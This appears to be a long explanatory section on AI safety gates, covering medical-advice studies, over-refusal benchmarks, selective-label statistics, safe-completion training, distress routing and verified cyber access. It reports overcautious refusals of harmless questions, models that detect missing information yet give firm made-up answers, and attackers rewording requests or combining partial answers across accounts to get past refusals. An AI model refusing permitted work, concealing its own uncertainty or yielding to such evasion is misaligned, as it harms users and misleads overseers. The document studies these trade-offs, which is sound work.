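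The evidence on whether newer models give better advice is mixed. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall than older ones. Reasoning models did get better at recognising cases that needed only self-care. The study ended before the models of late 2026 came out and didn't involve patients, so it addresses only part of OpenAI's reply.

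The interview, which Bean recommended, has stronger support. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, like an ordinary chatbot, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the agents that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Letting the agent choose its own questions worked about as well as using standard questions from medical training.

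The agents' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone. But a correct diagnosis on a list doesn't ensure that the patient makes a better decision. The Oxford participants often failed to use correct suggestions already in their conversations, and an interview mainly helps by finding symptoms that patients haven't mentioned.

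Some evidence suggests that structured tools improve decisions. In the randomised trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people who used Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised the accuracy of their decisions about seeking care from 53.2% to 64.5%. Accuracy barely changed among people who used ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Most of the difference came from minor illnesses, where ChatGPT users' accuracy in recognising that they could look after themselves fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Ada users who started with the wrong choice and got correct advice switched to the right choice only 37% of the time, so the app lost much of its value because people didn't follow it.

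*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson et al., 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same model. One guided people through preparing for a medical appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. The study included 802 adults. Clinicians who didn't know which chatbot they were rating preferred the guided one, and so did the patients.

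Most research on health chatbots still doesn't measure what people do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of trust in chatbots' advice relied largely on what people said they intended to do. A partial exception is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which Xi (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*. It tracked both patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom checker, and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care.

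Missing details are a problem in law as well as medicine. *LexPilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which students read about a real Chinese civil case and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, while other students included 68.1% in messages that were nearly as long. With only eight people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain.

These results mean that an answer's value depends partly on how the system conducts the conversation. A model that guesses from one vague message may help little more than a refusal would, but the same model could help a good deal if it asked where the pain is and how long it has lasted. A developer who sees poor results from real users might improve the model's questions before deciding to gate the subject.

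### What gating all health questions would lose

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied real conversations instead of invented cases. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated the safety of the responses and classified about one in five conversations as high-risk.

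Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of requests for general health information, which were the most common kind of request in every country. A gate on all health questions would therefore block many answers that were probably fine. Limiting the gate to symptoms and conditions would target the riskier questions, but people also ask about symptoms when deciding whether to seek care, so wrongly refusing those questions could do more harm.

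Giving the judge details from the user's earlier conversations also changed its ratings, raising the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast might suit a healthy adult but endanger someone who had mentioned an eating disorder weeks earlier, and a gate that checks only the current message can't distinguish the two.

In this data, the high-risk share rose with newer models from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise could come from people bringing harder questions to models they trusted more. Also, a language model rated the risk, and the researchers didn't follow up to find out who was harmed.

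### Refusing too often and not often enough

A system can refuse questions it should answer or answer questions it should decline. Researchers have mostly measured these failures separately. Early tests of needless refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, measured how often a model refused harmless questions that look harmful. More recent figures come from specialised tests, such as SecureBio's biology test, and from live traffic.

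An average rate across live traffic can hide a much higher rate for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges overall. If biologists produced 1% of the traffic and all of the flagged exchanges were theirs, the system would stop 5% of what biologists asked.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite failure, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines, asks for the missing detail or makes clear that it is uncertain.

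Performance varied widely across these datasets. Models did almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions, but they almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them 24% less likely to abstain when they should, and letting them reason for longer generally made this worse. Some models' reasoning contained doubt, but they still made up the missing facts and gave a firm answer. Careful instructions from the developer helped but did not solve the problem.

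The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems. But the Oxford trial suggests that the failure on incomplete questions is important, since patients often leave out symptoms. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation, finding that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to report this to the user. If current models do the same, developers might be able to train a probe on a model's activations to identify these cases, then have the gate prompt the user for more information.

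Kirichenko and colleagues also found that when models abstained, they were usually right to. This is compatible with complaints about over-refusal, because most of the study's questions weren't dangerous and would rarely trigger a safety gate.

These benchmarks count failures but don't measure what the user loses from each one. Refusing to name a film's director and refusing to explain a warning sign of stroke each count as one needless refusal. A developer could weight each question by the value of its answer, but would first need evidence about what people do when they get the answer and when they don't.

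### Mistakes that leave no trace

When a developer's gate stops a question, the developer also loses the chance to find out whether stopping it was a mistake. If the gate lets a question about a liver enzyme through and the answer is wrong, the patient may complain or a reviewer may notice. If the gate stops the question, there is no answer to check. The patient may later miss a follow-up appointment, but nobody is likely to connect that with the gate.

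Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that person before trial, so the data can't show whether the defendants who stayed in jail would have appeared. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and others formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to certain patients, estimates of how well doctors diagnose the disease can be wrong.

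*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

For a gate, Y* is 1 if answering the query would have led to harm and 0 if not. Z is 1 if the gate let the query through and 0 if the gate stopped it, and Y is the harm the developer can observe. For every stopped query, Z is 0, so Y is 0 whatever Y* was. The developer would observe no harm from the stopped queries whether the gate had stopped 5,000 attacks or 5,000 harmless questions.

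When a gate stops a query, there is no answer to review, so it is easier to notice that the gate is too lenient than that it is too strict. Suppose the gate stops every query that scores above 0.9. To decide whether to lower the threshold to 0.8, the developer can review the answers to queries that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, but to decide whether to raise it to 0.95, it has no answers to review for queries between 0.9 and 0.95. A developer that responds only to visible mistakes will therefore tend to make its gate stricter over time.

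Gates are in one way easier to study than judges, because the developer can save the text and scores that determine a gate's decision. A judge may notice things that never enter the court record, which makes it hard to compare released defendants with jailed ones.

Statistical corrections commonly assume that every case has some chance of entering the data, which statisticians call the positivity assumption. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption rarely holds when people always screen out the same obvious cases. A gate with a fixed threshold violates it completely, because no query above the threshold ever gets an answer, which leaves nothing to compare.

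### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study a version of this problem called apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by Helmbold and others (1992, 2000), who imagined a learner in a packaging plant that looks at apples one at a time and decides which to taste. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten, so the learner never finds out about the ones it skips.

A gate gets evidence about whether a query was safe to answer only when it answers. Suppose a gate starts with the rule that questions about snake venom are dangerous. It blocks everyone who asks how scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from research on snake venom, so it gets no evidence that the rule is too broad.

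In the formal version, the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the correct label only when it predicts 1. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a set of possible rules learnable if the learner's expected number of extra mistakes, compared with the best rule in the set, grows more slowly than the number of cases, T. For example, a learner that made √T extra mistakes would make 100 in the first 10,000 cases (1%) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1%).

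*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every label, is also learnable when the learner sees labels only for the cases it predicts as 1. The learner doesn't need to make random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose the order of the cases, much like a reviewer working through a backlog.

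These guarantees are less reassuring for a system that decides whether to answer weapons queries, because they count all mistakes equally and a single mistake on such a query could be catastrophic. The system would also have to answer some queries it classifies as dangerous in order to learn from the results.

Helmbold's method finds missed cases by checking a random selection of those the learner would have skipped. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses this method to check a classifier that decides when to ask an expert for help. A developer can apply the same principle to stopped queries, but usually has to find a safer way to check them than answering them.

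### How developers can find the mistakes

One safer way to find queries that a new gate would wrongly stop is a silent trial run, like the month-long shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues used. Users still get the existing system's answers, so reviewers can read the answers to queries the gate would have stopped and judge whether stopping those queries would have been a mistake.

A trial can show only where the new gate is stricter than the old one. If both gates stop a question about captopril, there is still no answer to review. Someone also has to read at least a sample of the flagged queries to find out how many should have been stopped.

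Reading a sample works well for stopped queries. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the gate stopped about 5,095, of which 95 were harmful. A random sample of 400 would contain seven or eight harmful ones. If reviewers found eight, they could estimate the gate's precision at 2% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 4%). The developer would then know roughly how many harmless users the gate affects, but not what those users lost.

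The gate let through five harmful exchanges, and a random sample of 10,000 would include one of them only about once in 200 tries. Developers can do better by sampling more heavily from queries with scores just below the threshold. If they review one in 100 of those, each harmful query they find represents about 100 in that group. But they will still miss attacks that score very low.

For subjects with lower stakes, a developer could answer a small random share of the queries that the gate would normally stop. For example, it could answer 1% of these queries about voter registration, check the answers for accuracy, and ask users whether the answers helped. This would satisfy the positivity assumption, because every query would have some chance of getting an answer. Doing the same for queries about weapons would be reckless, because attackers could resubmit a query until it was answered.

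Users can also report mistakes through appeals, which give reviewers information they lack. A vaccine researcher, for example, can explain why a stopped question was legitimate and what harm the delay caused. However, people who appeal aren't a random sample. A researcher with a deadline has more reason to appeal than someone who can run a web search instead, and a sick patient may give up. Attackers can appeal too. Appeals can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought of, but a low number of appeals doesn't prove that a gate makes few mistakes.

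Reviewing samples and deciding appeals both require the developer to keep users' questions, which reduces users' privacy, especially when the questions are medical. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe health conversations as among the most private things that people type. They also note that companies publish only aggregate analyses, without users' demographics, so outside researchers have almost no way to study the conversations.

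Their own study shows one way to reduce that downside. Participants chose to donate their conversation histories, and a program on each participant's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. But the sample included only people on a paid online work platform who were willing to share their conversations, and people with the most sensitive health problems may well have declined.

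A developer can also limit how long it keeps data, as Anthropic does by keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. A short limit reduces what a leak could expose, but it makes delayed harm harder to trace. A patient might not discover for months that reassuring advice was wrong, and by then the conversation would be gone.

Privacy protections can also conflict with safer answers. The earlier conversations that revealed which advice was dangerous for a particular user contained details about illnesses, mental health, family and money. A system may give harmful advice if it can't use those details. But some people may avoid asking about an addiction or an abortion if the system keeps what they tell it, and the developer will have no record of the questions they didn't ask.

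## What should happen to a query that is stopped?

Refusal is the easiest response for a developer to build, but the worst for harmless users. The system can instead give part of the answer, pass the query to a different model, or check who is asking. Each of these alternatives works against only some risks.

| Response | Where it works best | What a harmless user loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
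| Refusal | Requests where any real help is dangerous | The whole answer | The user rewords the request until the gate lets it through |
| Partial answer | Misuse that depends on precise detail | The detail | An attacker combines several partial answers |
| Less capable model | Misuse that needs expert help | The difference in quality | The weaker model still knows enough to help |
| More careful model | Distress or a likely error | Some speed, and the model they chose | The second model is no better at the task |
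| Verified access | Risky work with many legitimate experts | Time and privacy, or the whole answer if they can't pass the checks | An attacker passes the checks or takes over an approved account |

### Which way to route a query

Sending a stopped query to a weaker model reduces the risk of misuse but raises the risk of error. When a user is in distress, the risk is more like error than misuse, because the model has to detect what the message implies and respond well.

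A gate built to reduce one risk can increase another. Suppose Fable 5 misreads 2% of lab reports and its fallback misreads 5% (both figures are invented). If a biology gate wrongly sends 10,000 patients' lab report questions to the fallback, 300 more patients get a wrong reading. The developers built that gate to stop weapons work, so they could easily overlook the extra misreadings.

Some queries raise every concern at once. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could be a parent whose toddler has opened the packet, a person considering suicide or, much more rarely, a poisoner. If the topic classifier outputs only "overdose", the gate has no basis for deciding where to send the query. Even though misuse is possible, the weaker model is a poor choice because the parent and the suicidal person both need a model that recognises an emergency. A capable model that limits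 what it says could help them both without giving the poisoner much useful information.

### Partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this approach fails. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the specifications of a circuit that ignites fireworks material from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the request like an engineering exercise, but refused in one line when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms.

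Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, assesses the answer instead of the user. In the first stage of training, a reasoning model reads the safety policy alongside a prompt and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and omits operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and response from the prompt alone.

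The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and gets a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for instance with a safer alternative. OpenAI's policy allows a model to explain how thieves steal cars, but only as a broad overview of commonly known methods. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

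| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step method for one make of car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with too much detail on one method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview scores highest, and the bare refusal scores almost nothing. But multiplying the scores means that a little extra helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. If the over-detailed answer broke the policy only slightly, with s = 0.8, it would score 0.72, which is higher than the compliant overview. Only a severe or definite violation, with s = 0, is certain to score lower than the overview.

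OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to suit the new training. Models previously had to refuse any prompt that asked for instructions for wrongdoing or came too close to asking. Now the test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Models should still refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

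To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably mild. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts it rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives as much as 3.

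Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old one. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These reviewers weren't specialists in weapons or hacking, so their ratings are better evidence of how helpful the answers were than of how dangerous they were.

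The differences were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so the differences can't all be attributed to safety training.

### What later models report

OpenAI has kept the approach. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, safe completion became the standard style of refusal in September 2025. A year later, the main safety measure in the GPT-6 Astra system card was the "safe completion rate". Despite its name, a bare refusal would get full marks on this measure, which checks only that a response and any actions stay within policy. OpenAI therefore counts needless refusals separately. Its biology results, without the extra classifiers that guard the finished product, were:

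| Prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use, handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor but was slightly less safe. Astra was much safer than Sol, but its rate of needless refusals was twice as high (2.2% versus 1.1%). OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures when all subjects are combined, so the trade-off between safety and needless refusals seems to persist mainly in the highest-stakes subjects.

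A patient attacker can also collect partial answers. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts. The reward in Yuan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time, so a model could comply with the policy in every answer and still supply most of a harmful plan.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method that gives an attacker fewer pieces of information. The system still refuses the same queries, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is kinder to the user than a one-line refusal, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the restricted information.

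### Sending distressed users to another model

OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would send acutely distressed users to reasoning models because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, and said that the model now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. It began routing them to GPT-5 Instant so that people would get a helpful response sooner. If OpenAI's comparison is right, distressed users needed a model with suitable training, and long reasoning was a substitute for that training.

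Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported clinicians' ratings. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model that some subscribers still preferred. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where the user seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is nearly the relevant comparison for users who had chosen GPT-4o, because routing replaced GPT-4o's response with one from GPT-5.

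The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. They also rated the model's responses, so their ratings don't show whether anyone called a crisis line.

Automated tests showed a much bigger improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses in the mental health test rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October one. But OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, which made a low starting score almost certain, so the clinicians' smaller figures are more believable.

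### Complaints about silent switching

In late September 2025, paying subscribers complained that ChatGPT was moving them off the models they had chosen. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and argued that adults should choose the model that fits their tolerance for risk. Users couldn't turn the routing off. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley said only that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

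The routing was also broader than OpenAI had first announced. The Decoder points out that the company had described a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics generally. Turley had called the switches temporary, but one subscriber's forum post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, describes a chat that stayed on a restricted model whatever the topic, which the subscriber suspected was a bug.

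Many of the people who had their messages rerouted were probably not in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and acknowledges that finding a useful share of them means accepting false positives. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in a million messages it would catch 450 of the 500 that show signs of suicidal thinking and reroute about 10,000 others, or 22 ordinary messages for each correct detection. That is reasonable if the substitute model is nearly as good for ordinary users. The complaints suggest that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued the model they had picked. For example, a novelist who had spent weeks developing a voice with GPT-4o would lose it partway through writing a grief scene.

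Whether to tell users about a switch is a separate question from whether to make it. A notice could upset somebody in crisis, who might read it as an accusation. But a novelist whose query is switched by mistake can't report the error without knowing about the switch, so OpenAI loses one of the few ways to find its detector's false positives. Anthropic labels Fable 5's fallback answers, so telling users is at least practical.

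Part of this dispute ended in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and so could no longer move users from it to another model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models. That change applied to hard questions in general, and OpenAI had already moved distress routing to GPT-5 Instant by then.

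The safeguards OpenAI has described since then depend less on switching models and more on giving the current model context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and to use its short safety notes from earlier ones. The model can then withhold a dangerous detail, which is safe completion applied to distress. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes, which is encouraging after the complaints of 2025.

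### Checking who is asking

Cybersecurity experts get little use from a weaker model or a general answer. Someone repairing a software flaw often has to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the repair works. An attacker needs the same code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's verification scheme that February, gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. Restrictions had therefore caused "friction for good-faith work", and OpenAI proposed to loosen them for people whose identity it had checked.

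OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. The user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in widely used web software. The default GPT-5.5 either blocks the chat or offers harmless substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. When the user asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of users, builds the attack and tries it on a local test service. OpenAI says it trained this variant mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

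The scheme now runs under the name Daybreak. By late November 2026 it had these levels:

| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Ordinary safeguards |
| Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some others, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Red | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

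According to OpenAI's help page, reviewers consider an applicant's identity, intended use and risk. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users have to turn on the looser setting, can't offer it to customers, and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In June 2026, OpenAI also began requiring phishing-resistant logins for individuals who use its most permissive cyber models, because anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's access.

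In OpenAI's tests, the looser setting, Daybreak Blue, raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% on both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra is also stricter with accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, refusing a wider range of cyber requests from them than from everyone else.

### Sorting users or blocking subjects

OpenAI defends verification as the fairer policy. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, says that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. OpenAI had also argued in February that other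 developers would soon offer many models with similar skills, some free to download, so defenders should get strong tools first.

Verification can let a gate answer people it would otherwise refuse. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for a working exploit, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the gate should stop any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the gate uses only the subject, every request has a 1% chance of being harmful, so it should refuse them all. Now suppose an identity check approves 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. The approved group contains 5,940 defenders and two attackers, so the chance of harm falls to 0.03%, and the gate should answer everyone in that group.

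The other 3,960 defenders still get a refusal, and the benefit to the approved defenders depends on how well the check keeps attackers out. If stolen accounts and false documents let in 20% of the attackers instead of 2%, the chance of harm in the approved group is 0.34%, and the gate should go back to refusing everyone. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts and trusted users who exceed their permissions.

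*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, argues that "a forbidden model is mostly forbidden to people who ask". It cites a Discord group that worked out the address of a restricted Anthropic model from the company's naming conventions and a contractor's access. A stricter application form would not have stopped them. But this criticism applies to any restricted model, and it doesn't favour blocking a subject for everyone over sorting users.

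The stronger objection is about who gets left out. People under 18 can't join Daybreak at all. Freelance researchers can apply for Blue but not Red, so even those with excellent records will ordinarily meet the standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. A bank's security team, by contrast, can apply to have those refusals reduced. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving selected maintainers of critical open-source projects conditional access to Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. Biology has similar gaps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe free academic seats for approved life-science labs, but only labs at US universities can apply, and access to the specialised model GPT-Rosalind requires a further check.

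OpenAI's criteria also fit poorly with Matin's principle. Reviewers consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours large, established defenders over a student or a two-person firm. That may be a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it means OpenAI chooses which defenders get an advantage, whereas a subject-wide block at least treats them all alike.

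OpenAI presents some of these limits as temporary. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, it said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that Daybreak Blue would later open advanced defensive work to more people. Nearly three months later, Blue alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place. Users also had to belong to an organisation with Red approval.

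The worse a miss would be, the less verification can replace a subject-wide block. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a refusal instead of 1,000, the threshold in the invented example would drop to about 0.01%. Even if the check kept out 98% of attackers, the two left among 5,942 approved users would then be too many. A developer could still verify users in such a domain, but would also have to check each request. OpenAI keeps some blocks even for Red users, whose organisations it has approved.

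## When does handing a query to a person help?

A system can also pass a query to a person, such as a doctor or a safety reviewer. People are slower than models and make mistakes of their own, so this isn't always an improvement. The system should hand over a case when

person's expected loss + cost of time and delay < model's expected loss

Deciding when to hand a query to a person is similar to deciding when to abstain under Chow's rule, but Chow's rule treats the penalty for abstaining as fixed. The expected loss from handing over a query varies, because people judge some kinds of case well and others badly.

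### Where the person is weak

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the problem of when to hand a case to a person "learning to defer". They imagine a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on melanomas without pigment. If it considered only its own confidence, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

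The table below uses invented accuracies. A mistake costs 10, and using the doctor's time costs 0.5.

| Case | Model is right | Doctor is right | Model's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mole | 95% | 92% | 0.5 | 1.3 | Model |
| Mole without pigment | 70% | 60% | 3.0 | 4.5 | Model |
| Rash in a patient on several drugs | 85% | 97% | 1.5 | 0.8 | Doctor |

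If the gate handed over every case in which the model was less than 80% sure, it would wrongly send the moles without pigment to the doctor and leave the rashes to the model. Madras and colleagues prove that a rule based on the model alone is a special case of their rule, where the person's loss is the same on every case.

To learn the better rule, a system needs records of what people decided in past cases and whether they were right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one option, "defer", to the list of labels that a classifier can choose. For each training case, the classifier's loss is

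−log p(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Training always rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a high probability, but rewards "defer" only on cases that the expert judged correctly. The classifier therefore learns which cases the expert tends to get right, without having to predict the expert's answers. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed cost of consulting the expert, β, in the penalty for deferring, which it writes as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β.

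A simpler method trains the model by itself, estimates separately how often the expert would be right, and lets whichever seems more reliable decide. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a small model's limited capacity on cases the expert already handles well. In one test, they used real people's labels for small pictures to simulate a typical human annotator. The simpler method was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the annotator alone at 95.2%. Training the model and the deferral rule together raised the score to 96.3%, with the model deciding about half the pictures. In a test on offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well. A large language model's capacity is less limited, so the simpler method may be good enough for a chatbot, but it still requires an estimate of the person's accuracy.

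Handing cases to a fair person doesn't guarantee a fair result. In the tweet test, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other tweets. Mozannar and Sontag then paired it with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups and whose gap was 3 points. Under the simpler method, the combined system's gap rose to 44.9 points. Testing the model and the reviewers separately would not have revealed this, so a developer has to measure the whole system.

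Google DeepMind's CoDoC (2023) used learning to defer in medical imaging. It learned from past cases which of a diagnostic model's confidence scores to trust and when to rely on a clinician instead. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts with different costs, which would suit a clinic that can send a question to a nurse, a pharmacist or a specialist.

People often do better than a model because they have information it lacks. The doctor in the table might know that the patient once reacted badly to penicillin. A reviewer at an AI company usually has only the conversation, which was also given to the model. If a stranger asks how a virus enters cells, the reviewer is no better than the classifier at telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker, unless the reviewer can ask questions or check who the user is.

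### A doctor behind the chatbot

Google has tested an arrangement in which a doctor approves all individual medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical interviews. This version asks about symptoms and medical history but is not allowed to tell patients what condition they have or what to do. A second model checks each reply for individual advice and can rewrite it up to three times before the patient sees it.

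After the interview, AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, so patients can start without waiting for one.

Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios, going through each one once with AMIE, once with a physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and other physicians then rated the results.

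| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as graded by a model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality, including the review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

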